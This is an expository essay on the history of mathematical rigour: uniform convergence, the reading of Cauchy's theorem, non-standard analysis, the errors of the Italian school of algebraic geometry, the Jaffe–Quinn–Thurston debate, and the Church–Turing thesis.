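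Weierstrass published little of this, and it spread through his students' notes. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, finds the first verifiable trace of uniform convergence in notes from 1861, where "the same n" must work for all values of x. Historians often give 1841, the date on an early paper, but Viertel suspects that the paper was later revised. It was first printed in 1894, and it uses vertical bars for absolute values, which do not appear in the students' notes until the late 1860s. Viertel also knows of no place where Weierstrass refers to Cauchy's theorem, Seidel or Stokes.

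If Weierstrass did work independently of them, uniform convergence was more than a way to repair one theorem. In the 1861 lectures he also used it to justify differentiating a series term by term, and it is applied to integration in notes that Moritz Pasch took as a student in 1865. The concept therefore passes Feferman's test, that a hidden lemma found in one proof should help with others. But it spread slowly. In his 1865 textbook, Reinhold Hoppe promised a strict foundation for the calculus, but he used "the same degree" of convergence only to compare how fast two series converge.

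Many mathematicians had assumed that a continuous curve must have a tangent except at isolated points. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous function with no derivative anywhere:

f(x) = cos(πx) + a cos(bπx) + a² cos(b²πx) + …

Here a lies between 0 and 1, b is an odd whole number, and ab is greater than 1 + 3π/2. For example, a = ½ and b = 13 satisfy these conditions. The remainder after n terms is at most aⁿ/(1 − a) for every x, so the series converges uniformly. f is therefore continuous by the repaired version of Cauchy's theorem.

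Each cosine is smaller than the one before by a factor of a, but it oscillates b times as fast, so its steepest slope is ab times as great. These steep terms might still cancel. For each m, Weierstrass therefore took two points on the graph of f, one on each side of x, at horizontal distances between ½ and 1½ times 1/bᵐ, and considered the slope of the straight line from (x, f(x)) to each. The terms from aᵐ cos(bᵐπx) onwards reinforce one another and contribute at least ⅔(ab)ᵐ to the size of the slope. All the earlier terms together contribute less than π(ab)ᵐ/(ab − 1). The condition on ab ensures that this is less than the later terms' contribution. As m increases, the slopes on the two sides grow in size without limit and have opposite signs, so the graph has no tangent at x.

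Some leading mathematicians hated such functions. Lakatos quotes an 1893 letter in which Charles Hermite calls them "this lamentable plague of functions which have no derivatives". Henri Poincaré complained in 1908 that logic sometimes creates monsters, unlike the "honest functions which serve some purpose", though he conceded that the strange functions are logically the more general ones. In these passages, neither man points to a mistake in the proof. They object to the choice of subject, so their disagreement is about what mathematics is for rather than which steps are valid.

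### Whether Cauchy made a mistake

In Weierstrass's language, Cauchy's 1821 theorem looks like a plain error, because he assumed pointwise convergence where he needed uniform convergence. Grabiner wrote in 1983 that Cauchy had not distinguished the two. Others object that this reads later definitions into his words. *Abel's View of Abel's Theorem*, the text of a talk, defends Leonhard Euler against the same kind of reading, saying that he "was not trying unsuccessfully to describe a limit" when he defined the derivative.

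The best evidence for the opposing view is the 1853 paper. It requires convergence "always", although the 1821 theorem already required it at every ordinary value of x. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, propose that "always" adds infinitely small values of x. Cauchy tests the series at such a value when he takes n infinitely large and sets x = 1/n. His text also contains no statement in which "for every" and "there is" alternate, as they do in the modern definition. The 2017 paper is one of many in which Mikhail Katz and various collaborators defend the older infinitesimal methods, so the number of papers taking this view overstates how many scholars reached it independently.

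Enrico Giusti argued in 1984 that "always" means that one n works for every x, because that is how Cauchy's proof uses it. Cauchy's x = 1/n can stand for the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … of ordinary numbers and need not be infinitely small. This reading also makes the 1853 theorem true, because on a closed interval a series of continuous functions converges uniformly exactly when sₙ(xₙ) converges for every convergent sequence of points xₙ. According to nLab, Lakatos took the related position that Cauchy's variables were moving quantities and that neither Weierstrass's definitions nor modern infinitesimals capture them.

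Both readings make sense of what Cauchy wrote in 1853, but neither settles what he meant in 1821. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) observes that Abel took the original condition to mean convergence at ordinary points. If Cauchy had meant more, he could have corrected Abel in one sentence. He didn't, which counts somewhat against the charitable reading, though he may have had other reasons for his silence. Bascelli and colleagues leave open whether Cauchy changed his condition or only clarified it.

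The missing condition is the same in either language. If h is infinitely small, x + h is not an ordinary point, and convergence at ordinary points does not guarantee a small remainder there. The dispute is about what Cauchy meant by "converges", and nobody in it defends the theorem with pointwise convergence.

### Infinitesimals with exact rules

According to *Cauchy's continuum* (2011), most mathematicians worked with infinitesimals until about 1870. Weierstrass's school then removed them from rigorous proofs. In 1908 the German mathematician Felix Klein wrote that progress with infinitesimals was not impossible, but that nobody had yet achieved anything positive.

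In the 1960s Abraham Robinson defined infinitesimals rigorously, using an enlarged number system called the hyperreals. One way to build the hyperreals is to treat each infinite sequence of ordinary numbers as a single number. Two sequences count as equal if they agree at "almost all" positions. To make this precise, a fixed rule assigns every set of positions a size of 0 or 1, with 0 for every finite set, and "almost all" means a set of size 1. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … is then an infinitesimal. It is positive, but it is smaller than any ordinary positive number, because all but finitely many of its entries are smaller than that number. The rule relies on an object called a free ultrafilter, which Bascelli and colleagues trace to Alfred Tarski in 1930, so Cauchy could not have had this construction in mind.

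The derivative of x² can now be calculated almost as it was before Berkeley. If x increases by a nonzero infinitesimal o, then x² increases by 2xo + o², and dividing by o gives 2x + o. The derivative is the one ordinary number infinitely close to this, which is 2x. The infinitesimal o never becomes zero. Rounding to the nearest ordinary number is a separate operation, with rules that Robinson could prove.

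His system did not justify everything that earlier mathematicians had done with infinitesimals. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports his verdict that the 1821 theorem is correct only with an extra assumption, either uniform convergence, which lets us choose n without regard to h, or equicontinuity, which lets us choose h without regard to n. Statements about ordinary numbers carry over to the hyperreals only if they have a certain logical form, and nLab shows that anyone who forgets this can "prove" the false theorem again.

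Nineteenth-century mathematicians had good reason to reject infinitesimals, because nobody could state consistent rules for them, but any who expected that nobody ever would were wrong. Weierstrass's results still held when infinitesimals returned. Edward Nelson later gave a version of Robinson's theory in which every theorem about ordinary mathematics also has a proof in standard set theory, so infinitesimals gave mathematicians a second acceptable way to reach the same conclusions.

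### Why most results survived

Abel was puzzled that such loose reasoning had led to so few paradoxes. His explanation, which Lakatos quotes, was that analysts had mostly studied functions they could write as power series.

Eighteenth-century mathematicians relied on uniform convergence without ever stating it as a condition, and their usual examples, power series, satisfied it automatically. If a power series converges at some positive number r, its terms there all stay below some bound M in size. For any x between −r/2 and r/2, the term containing xᵏ is then at most M/2ᵏ in size, so the remainder after n terms is at most 2M/2ⁿ. This bound does not depend on x, so the convergence is uniform on that interval. The same argument works with any other positive fraction below 1 in place of ½.

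They could also often check their answers by other means. Berkeley, for example, confirmed the tangent to the parabola with a theorem of Apollonius from some two thousand years earlier. The impression that most results survived is also subject to a selection effect, because it isn't based on a count and favours the results that people kept using and proved again.

So the record supports working under loose standards where the objects are familiar and the answers can be compared with something else. It gives much less support for doing so in new areas. Once mathematicians began using Fourier's series, the unstated condition no longer held automatically, and nothing in the old proofs showed that it could fail.

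Checking examples did not always help. Houzel (2021), in *The Work of Niels Henrik Abel*, describes a test proposed by the mathematician Olivier, which says that a series with terms aₙ converges if n × aₙ tends to zero. In 1828 Abel refuted it with aₙ = 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm. Here n × aₙ is 1/log n, which tends to zero, but the sum grows without limit. It grows so slowly that a calculation would have seemed to support Olivier. Starting from n = 2, the sum is about 3.4 after a million terms and about 4.1 after a trillion. Abel also proved that no test of this kind can work, whatever function of n replaces the factor n.

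Even Abel did not always avoid the gap he had exposed. In the paper containing the footnote about Cauchy, he stated a further theorem about power series whose coefficients vary continuously with a second variable. Houzel points out that Abel's proof uses a bound that tends to zero for each value of that variable, but not necessarily at the same rate for all of them. Abel seems to have been dissatisfied with the proof, because he tried again in a manuscript he probably wrote in late 1827. That proof also fails, because he picks out one term of the series and overlooks that the choice may change as the variable approaches its limit.

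## Relying on expert intuition: Italian algebraic geometry and the 1993 dispute over speculative mathematics

By 1900 mathematicians could state conditions such as uniform convergence exactly, and Hilbert had shown how to do geometry without relying on drawings. Even so, the Italian school of algebraic geometry, led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, worked largely by intuition. It was one of the most successful groups of the next thirty years and discovered a body of theorems that mathematicians still use, but some of the theorems in its later work were false.

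### How the school worked

Algebraic geometry is the study of curves, surfaces and other shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as x² + y² + z² = 1. The Italians used complex numbers as coordinates, so their surfaces have four real dimensions and nobody can picture them directly. Curves were easier because a smooth curve with complex coordinates is an ordinary two-dimensional surface, and mathematicians can sort such curves into types by their number of holes, the g in Euler's formula. Algebraic surfaces have two counterparts of g, called the geometric genus and the arithmetic genus. Their difference q is called the surface's irregularity, and a surface is regular if q = 0.

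*Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* quotes Castelnuovo's 1928 description of the method. He and his colleagues built many surfaces in their minds and placed them in two imaginary display cases, one for regular surfaces and one for irregular ones. They guessed at properties that both kinds might share and built new examples to test each guess. They looked for a proof only if the guess survived. In this way they classified surfaces into a few large families. Kunihiko Kodaira and the school of Igor Shafarevich later redid the classification with modern methods and found it essentially right.

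Enriques often felt no need for the last stage. On a walk, after they had tried and failed to prove a certain statement, his student Fabio Conforto told him that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that Conforto might as well deny seeing the dog. Conforto wrote in 1947 that the statement perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

The Italian geometers knew what a proof should be. Enriques distinguished the small-scale logic of checking each step from the large-scale logic of how a whole theory fits together, and thought teachers paid too much attention to the first. Castelnuovo was more careful. In an 1889 paper he assumed, without proof, that the number of solutions to a certain counting problem stays the same when a curve splits into simpler pieces. He told his readers he was relying on intuition and some checks, and said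 such attempts help science if the author states what he has assumed and what he has proved. Felix Klein justified the assumption topologically in 1892, and Severi did so algebraically in 1921.

### A true theorem with no definition behind it

The school had the most trouble with a theorem about irregular surfaces. Curves on a surface come in continuous families. The theorem is that q independent ways of varying a curve remain once we count two curves as the same whenever a single function has one as its zeros and the other as its poles (the places where it becomes infinite).

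*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) traces the attempts to prove the theorem. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905. Henri Poincaré proved it in 1910 with methods from analysis, but the Italians wanted an algebraic and geometric proof. In 1921 Severi pointed out that his own early proof and Enriques's shared an unjustified assumption. Beniamino Segre, a former student of Severi's, published another faulty proof in 1938, and in 1942 Enriques and Severi each published one in the same Swiss journal. In a 1945 letter, Enriques admitted that his latest proof was wrong and said that finding the error had enabled him to see the one in Severi's.

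The error in Enriques's 1904 proof concerned curves that are "infinitely close" to a given curve. He showed that there were enough of them, but not that they belonged to a family of actual curves. In 1936 he explained the difficulty using surfaces that touch. We can illustrate his point with the plane z = 0 and the bent sheet z = y², which touch along the x-axis and meet nowhere else. If we move a tiny distance ε sideways from the axis, the sheet is at height ε² and the plane at height 0. If squares of tiny quantities count as zero, the new point lies on both surfaces, but no actual point off the axis does.

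Enriques therefore tried to continue his infinitely close curves to the second order, the third and so on. The algebraic geometer David Mumford translated this argument in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (2011) and judged that Enriques had the correct ideas but did not know how to make precise definitions. In particular, Enriques assumed that a construction that works for ordinary points also works for infinitely close ones. He called the proof fully rigorous, but Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book after his death, warned readers that the argument had many gaps.

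The gaps mattered because, as Mumford points out, the theorem is false in some number systems in which a prime p counts as zero. Any correct proof therefore has to use a fact that fails in those systems, and Enriques had never had to identify that fact.

### Two theorems that were false

Severi's later errors were more serious, because the statements themselves were wrong. A node is a point where a surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1946 Severi published a purported proof that a surface of degree 6 in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes. Wolf Barth later found one with 65:

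4(φ²x² − y²)(φ²y² − z²)(φ²z² − x²) = (1 + 2φ)(x² + y² + z² − 1)²

Here φ is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. Most of the nodes are easy to find. The left side is zero on six planes through the centre, and the right side is zero on a sphere. The planes cross in pairs along 15 lines, and each line meets the sphere at two points. Near each of these points, the left side behaves like a product uv of two small quantities and the right side like the square of a third, w, so the surface looks like the double cone uv = w². This gives 30 nodes. Each line has another node at infinity, which makes 45. The other 20 are the point (1, 1, 1) and its images under the symmetries of an icosahedron.

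The other claim, from 1934, concerned zero-cycles, which are finite collections of points with whole-number weights, such as 2P + Q. Two zero-cycles are rationally equivalent if we can turn one into the other by repeatedly taking a function on some curve in the surface and replacing its poles with its zeros. On a single curve of genus g, g parameters are enough to describe the equivalence classes of collections of n points, however large n is. Severi claimed that for any surface, too, there is a fixed number of parameters that is enough for every n.

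Mumford refuted this in 1968. A surface with positive geometric genus carries a form, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of directions at a point. Adding its values at n points gives a form on the space of all collections of n points, which has 2n dimensions. Mumford showed that this new form is zero on any two directions in which a collection can move without leaving its equivalence class. For most collections, by linear algebra, at most n such directions are independent. That leaves at least n of the 2n dimensions, so the number of parameters grows without limit as n does. The claim fails even for familiar surfaces, since every smooth surface of degree 4 or more in three-dimensional space has positive geometric genus.

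### The rebuilding, and who was to blame

From the 1930s Oscar Zariski rebuilt algebraic geometry on abstract algebra, and André Weil published new foundations in 1946. Alexander Grothendieck later gave Enriques's infinitely close objects an exact definition. In his theory of schemes, a point can have functions of the form a + bε on it, where ε is not zero but ε² is. In the example of the plane and the sheet, y = ε solves y² = 0, although the only ordinary solution is y = 0. The theory includes both kinds of solution, and mathematicians can use it to prove when a solution involving ε leads to an ordinary one. Mumford used it in a short 1966 book to give an algebraic proof of the theorem about irregular surfaces, more than sixty years after Enriques's first attempt.

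Historians and mathematicians disagree about what went wrong in Italy. In the email *Re: Errors in Mathematics* (1994), Mumford mostly blames Severi. He calls Castelnuovo totally rigorous. He knows of nothing false that Enriques published, and says Enriques openly admitted that some proofs did not cover every case. Severi, whom he calls "a fascist with a dictatorial temperament", made brilliant and correct discoveries early on, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books that Mumford considers full of garbage. By then outsiders no longer knew which results had proofs.

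Severi had unusual power. He was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and from 1939 he was president for life of the national institute for advanced mathematics, which he had founded. *A Fresh Look at Francesco Severi* (Goodstein and Babbitt, 2012) describes his eagerness to serve Mussolini's regime. In a letter to Segre included in *Francesco Severi* (Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo, 2018), he complains that people overrate Castelnuovo and Enriques, and says he is the only living Italian algebraic geometer to have created a school. Italy's racial laws of 1938 drove Enriques and Segre, who were Jewish, out of their university posts, which removed two of the people best able to contradict him. Foreign mathematicians were less deferential, and at the 1954 international congress Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi's talk so often that he could not finish it.

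De Toffoli and Fontanari put more weight on the community. They distinguish rigour, which makes it likely that someone could formalise a proof, from the criteria a group actually uses to accept one. In a healthy field, a proof's acceptance is a good guide to its rigour. In Italian algebraic geometry it stopped being one, and colleagues accepted several wrong proofs of one central theorem.

The dates support blaming the early and later errors on different causes. The faulty proofs of 1904 and 1905 went unchallenged for about fifteen years, well before Severi became dominant, and the main obstacle was a concept nobody could yet define. Severi was still willing to criticise his own work in 1921, and the two false theorems above date from after he had become dominant. Loose proofs were common in both periods, so looseness alone doesn't explain the decline, though it made the later errors harder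 to find. The evidence comes from only one school, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Voevodsky's fifteen years

Mathematicians' deference to experts can let an error survive even when no expert is dictatorial. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids can describe every topological space up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the structures they used cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere. Voevodsky thought Simpson was mistaken. In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, he wrote that he had remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

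Simpson had what Lakatos called a global counterexample, one that contradicts the theorem itself, but he had not found the step in the proof that failed. De Toffoli and Fontanari adopt the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's norm that a published proof should be detailed enough for readers to use any counterexample to find the faulty step. When readers can't find that step, they have two arguments that can't both be right and no easy way to choose between them.

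Voevodsky also blamed a system of trust based on reputation. He and Kapranov were well known by 1998. Other mathematicians came to doubt the theorem and stopped using it, but nobody confronted the two men. In 1999–2000 he had already been shocked to discover that a key lemma in his influential 1993 paper was false, although several groups had studied the paper in seminars. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He went on to work on proof assistants.

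Experts limit the damage from an error when they quietly avoid it. In a letter that Mumford circulated as *False theorems in print?* (1994), Barry Mazur describes a paper by a mathematician named Morin that contains an error. Gino Fano later cited the paper often, but only its correct part. Knowing what to avoid protects insiders, but a newcomer, or anyone else relying on the printed record, sees only a published theorem.

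### What Jaffe and Quinn proposed

By the early 1990s, physicists working on string theory and related subjects were producing striking mathematical predictions without proofs. The best known was Edward Witten, and some senior mathematicians were urging others to follow his example. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked how mathematicians could benefit from such work without repeating what had happened in Italy. They called speculative work "theoretical" and compared proof to experiment in physics, because each is used to correct speculation.

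They start from the view that speculation is useful. The Weil conjectures and the Langlands program guided whole fields, and Daniel Gorenstein's plan for classifying the finite simple groups coordinated work that filled an estimated 15,000 journal pages. In each case everyone knew, or soon realised, that the plan was speculative, and most of the credit went to the people who found the proofs.

They then argue that speculation does harm when mathematicians present it as established. Other people can't tell which results are safe to build on, students copy a style that only experienced mathematicians can manage, and the speculation goes astray because no proof corrects it. The least obvious harm concerns credit, because mathematicians rarely give it twice for the same result. A person who claims a theorem without proving it therefore leaves little reward for anyone who does the remaining work.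 Filling in the details of someone else's theorem earns much less credit than proving someone else's conjecture. Jaffe had seen this problem himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result he was trying to prove with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. When no proof had appeared two years later, the three resumed their work and found two. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

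Jaffe and Quinn therefore argue that authors should label unproved work and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves it. They say an author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally put a word such as "speculative" in the title, so that the warning also appears in citations. They also say journals should print an announcement only as the summary of a full paper they have already accepted.

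Castelnuovo's 1889 note is a small, harmless example of the practice. Some of Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales are ambiguous. In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced a theorem about the stability of planetary-type motion and outlined an argument. Others considered the outline insufficient, but Jaffe and Quinn concede that it touched on the main ideas, and complete proofs appeared within eight years. They also say that the insights in most of their examples seem to have been right, so their evidence is mainly of confusion and discouragement, and much less of false theorems.

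### The replies

The same journal published a collection of replies, *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994). Michael Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but found the article's tone too authoritarian. He argued that new ideas are often doubtful early on, and that a subject that insists on high standards from the start will stagnate. Saunders Mac Lane defended proof and saw no reason for mathematics to copy the style of physics. Another reply objected that "theoretical mathematics" already existted as applied mathematics, and that the proposal would in effect make it harder to use one of the few good links between fields.

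Atiyah's objection is mostly about timing, and labelling addresses part of it, since an author can still publish a doubtful idea if it is labelled as doubtful. But if departments and journals value labelled work less, people will have a reason to hide their doubts or keep their ideas to themselves. Jaffe and Quinn offer no evidence that labelling would avoid this problem.

In their *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn report that most mathematicians who contacted them were favourable. They also say that the editor sought out opposing views, partly from people Jaffe and Quinn had criticised. The printed replies are therefore a poor guide to what most mathematicians thought. Jaffe and Quinn add that their proposals applied only to people who wanted others to treat their work as mathematics.

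### Thurston's answer

Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised William Thurston for announcing a proof that Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces, have a particular kind of geometry, but never publishing it in full. They said his claim had become a roadblock. Thurston answers in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their scale from speculation to rigour leaves out most of what mathematicians do.

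Mathematicians, in his view, make progress by helping people understand mathematics, and theorems are only one means to that end. He compares the focus on theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then discovering that a list wasn't what one wanted. As an example of understanding, he lists different ways to think about a derivative: a ratio of infinitesimals, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and others. Precise definitions make them look equivalent, but a person who knows several can do more than a person who knows one. (Several responses to the AI proofs of 2026, including Hadari and Koberda's, return to this argument.)

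He also thinks mathematics is reliable mainly because many people think critically about its ideas, and only secondarily because of its documents. As a graduate student, he was suspicious of results that everybody quoted without proving. But when he asked about them, people could explain them or tell him who could. They also knew which published theorems were false. He concluded that mathematicians are not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct but are good at noticing where it might be weak. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, similarly describe a "smell" by which experts judge an argument before checking it.

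Thurston's example is Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly judged basically correct from its main ideas. It contained a gap, which Wiles repaired in about a year with help from Richard Taylor. The experts were right that the approach would work, but the 1993 argument was incomplete. The example supports Thurston on the value of expert judgment, but also Jaffe and Quinn, because somebody still had to check the details.

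The essay's most original evidence comes from Thurston's career. In the 1970s he proved major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published the most important ones in conventional papers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thinks the field still had interesting questions, but his papers assumed a background that few people shared, and newcomers saw little chance of proving anything that would earn them credit.

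Thurston therefore put more effort into sharing his ways of thinking about three-dimensional spaces. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list of about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring, but told him that their seminars had spent weeks on details he had left out. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but would have needed an hour with analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. The subject grew, other mathematicians wrote out full proofs of Thurston's conjecture for Haken manifolds, and in 2002–03 Grigori Perelman proved it for all three-dimensional spaces.

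The case of foliations shows that proving everything properly is not enough to keep mathematicians working in a field. Labelling speculative work would not have helped, since none of the work was speculative. But the case also fits Jaffe and Quinn's account of credit better than Thurston allows. People left because they thought Thurston had left them no theorems to prove, much as mathematicians avoid the work that remains after a premature claim. Thurston is vouching for his own reliability when he says his proofs have held up. The later history of three-dimensional spaces supports him, but it doesn't show that others could safely have worked in the same way.

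### When expert intuition has been reliable

Enriques and Severi worked on the same problems with similar methods, but Enriques's intuition held up much better. Mumford's explanation in 2011 was that Enriques's intuitions "never seemed to fail him", whereas Severi sometimes extended known theories to cases where they were quite wrong. Enriques preferred concrete examples, and in his 1945 letter he complained that Severi had moved to a more general case instead of clarifying the easiest one. Castelnuovo's display cases had the same purpose, which was to test a guess many times before anybody relied on it. Thurston likewise says that he tested his proof for Haken manifolds against independent information.

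How certain an expert feels is much less informative. Enriques was sure of his theorem and was right, but Voevodsky was sure for fifteen years and was wrong. Experts also seem better at judging whether a statement is true than whether a proof is complete. Enriques called his 1936 argument for a true theorem fully rigorous, but it wasn't. An expert's "I am convinced that this holds" therefore deserves a different amount of trust from the same expert's "I have proved this."

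Intuition has also worked better where other people could question it. When Thurston asked about a result as a student, somebody could give him reasons to judge. When Conforto asked Enriques for a reason, Enriques answered with a comparison to a dog. Enriques may well have seen something true, but Conforto could not use it or check it. Few people in Italy were in a position to press Severi for reasons, and in Voevodsky's case people who had doubts kept them to themselves. Thurston credits the reliability of mathematics to the community's critical thinking, but that thinking protects the community only if its members voice their objections.

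We can say in hindsight that Enriques's intuition was good, because later mathematicians proved what he had seen. An outsider in the early 1940s could not have used reputation to decide whether to trust Enriques or Severi, since both were eminent and both had published wrong proofs of the same theorem. There were some better signs in how the two men wrote. Enriques worked from easy cases that readers could follow, and in the preface to his last book he told them which parts were less certain. In a 1958 book, Severi restricted a principle he needed to certain cases, but then added that it was natural to suppose it was always true.

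## Turning an informal notion into an exact one: computability and randomness

Enriques lacked a definition for a notion that hardly anyone outside his field used. Mathematicians also sometimes want an exact definition of a notion that is already familiar. They can't prove in the ordinary way that a proposed definition is right, because a proof needs exact statements and the original notion is informal. In the twentieth century they faced this problem with "a function that a person can calculate by following rules" and "a random sequence". Logicians agreed on a definition of the first within about fifteen years, but the second still has several competing definitions.

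### Calculating by rote

A procedure is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes after finitely many steps, and can be carried out with only paper and pencil and without ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Describing an effective procedure is enough to show that one exists. Showing that none exists is harder, because it requires ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

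Logicians needed to settle this because of the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann in 1928 called the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem is to find an effective procedure that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", is provable.

The primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, don't include every function we can calculate. They are built up from counting by substitution and loops, and the number of rounds in a loop must be fixed before it begins. They include addition, multiplication and powers. Each has a finite recipe, so we can list them as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. We can calculate g(n) by finding the nth recipe, following it and adding 1. But g differs from every fₙ at n, so it isn't primitive recursive. In 1928 Ackermann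 described a specific calculable function that is not primitive recursive.

### Why Gödel rejected Church's definition

In the mid-1930s the American logician Alonzo Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the λ-definable ones, whose values can be computed by repeated substitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) cites a letter in which Church reported that Kurt Gödel considered the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel had introduced another class, the general recursive functions, in 1934, but he wasn't convinced that it covered every kind of recursion. He suggested to Church that they state axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculability and reason from those.

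Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the λ-definable and the recursive functions are the same. In 1936 Church offered this agreement between two very different definitions as evidence for his proposal, which he presented as a definition. Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". According to Kleene, Gödel seems to have accepted the proposal only after seeing Alan Turing's work.

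Agreement between definitions shows that they are all right or all wrong. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The primitive recursive functions illustrate the danger. They are also exactly the functions that a computer can calculate with programs whose loops all have a length fixed in advance. These two descriptions agree, but both leave out Ackermann's function. (A shared blind spot is also possible when several AI systems agree.)

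Church also had a more direct argument. He treated a calculation as a derivation in a formal logic and showed that the function being calculated is recursive if each rule of the logic is. But he had no good argument that every effective rule is recursive, which was the claim he was trying to establish, applied to a single step.

### Turing's analysis

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Turing asked what such a person can do while working by rote, and listed these limits:

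- The person writes symbols in squares on paper and can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol.
- The person sees at most a fixed number of squares at once, and can shift attention only a fixed distance at a time.
- The person has finitely many relevant states of mind. The current state and the visible symbols determine what happens next.
- Each elementary step changes at most one symbol, and it may also involve a shift of attention or a change of state.

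A finite table can therefore describe everything the person does. Turing defined a machine that follows such a table while reading and writing on a tape, one square at a time. For example, a machine needs only one working state to add 1 to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left, and if it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Where a person would see several squares at once, the machine can inspect them one after another.

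Turing argued that written notes could replace a person's states of mind in a calculation. After every step, the person could leave a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. The calculation would then depend only on the note and the symbols on the paper. This addresses the possible objection that states of mind can do more than a machine's settings.

Turing's argument gives a theorem with an informal premise. If his list of limits is right, a machine of his kind can calculate any function that a person can calculate by rote. Readers still have to judge the premise without a proof, but they can consider one modest claim at a time, such as the claim that a person cannot tell infinitely many symbols apart. A sceptic has to name a limit that someone working by rote could exceed. Turing's analysis also fills the gap in Church's argument, because the elementary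 steps are so simple that a machine can plainly carry them out. The analysis resembles the approach Gödel had suggested to Church.

Gödel later called Turing's analysis "correct … beyond any doubt". Turing had shown that his machines calculate exactly the λ-definable functions, so Church had already identified the right functions. Turing's analysis gave Gödel a convincing reason to believe this. The claim that Turing machines can calculate every effectively calculable function is now called the Church–Turing thesis.

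The argument against primitive recursion doesn't refute the thesis. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, explains that the list of machines includes some that never finish on certain inputs. If the nth machine runs forever on input n, calculating its answer plus 1 also runs forever, so there is no contradiction. Church and Turing each used the thesis to show that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. Hilbert and Ackermann had written in 1928 that they expected a systematic treatment of the formulas to be possible, but removed this sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

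### Remaining doubts about the thesis

Turing's student Robin Gandy thought that Turing had argued "much too briefly" that calculations on a two-dimensional page can always be done on a one-dimensional tape. Turing's list also doesn't obviously apply to machines that change many symbols at once. In 1980 Gandy stated four axioms for a broad class of such machines and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any of them. In 1972 Gödel objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. This is a serious objection to the view that all mathematical thought is mechanical, but a weaker objection to Turing's account of following fixed rules.

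Other logicians have derived versions of the thesis from axioms about computation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a proof can convince only people who accept that the axioms describe effective calculation satisfactorily, which is again an informal claim.

Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing analysed the concept of calculability. Turing machines handle symbols, so we need a way to match symbols with numbers before we can say which function of numbers a machine calculates. Under some matchings, a machine would count as calculating a function that is not calculable. To exclude these, we have to require that the matching itself be calculable, which makes the analysis circular. If Rescorla is right, a definition can pick out exactly the calculable functions without explaining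 what calculability is.

### Squeezing an informal notion between two exact ones

Kreisel believed that people can sometimes prove things about informal notions, and he called the method informal rigour. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) traces it to lectures and papers of the mid-1960s, including a talk at a London conference that Lakatos organised. Kreisel accepted that an informal notion usually seems ambiguous when people first examine it. He thought that a few distinctions often resolve the ambiguity, even though people suspect an endless chain of further ones.

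His best-known example is now called a squeezing argument. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives its general form. Let I be the informal notion, and let S and N be exact ones. The premises are:

1. Everything that is S is I.
2. Everything that is I is N.
3. Everything that is N is S.

The first two premises rest on our informal understanding of I, and the third is a mathematical theorem. If all three are true, I, S and N apply to exactly the same things. Most informal notions don't satisfy the third premise. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many men over five feet are not over seven.

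Kreisel applied the argument to logical validity. Informally, an inference is valid because of its form if no reinterpretation of its names and predicates makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If S means "has a proof in a standard system of first-order logic", the first premise holds because each rule of the system preserves truth under every reinterpretation.

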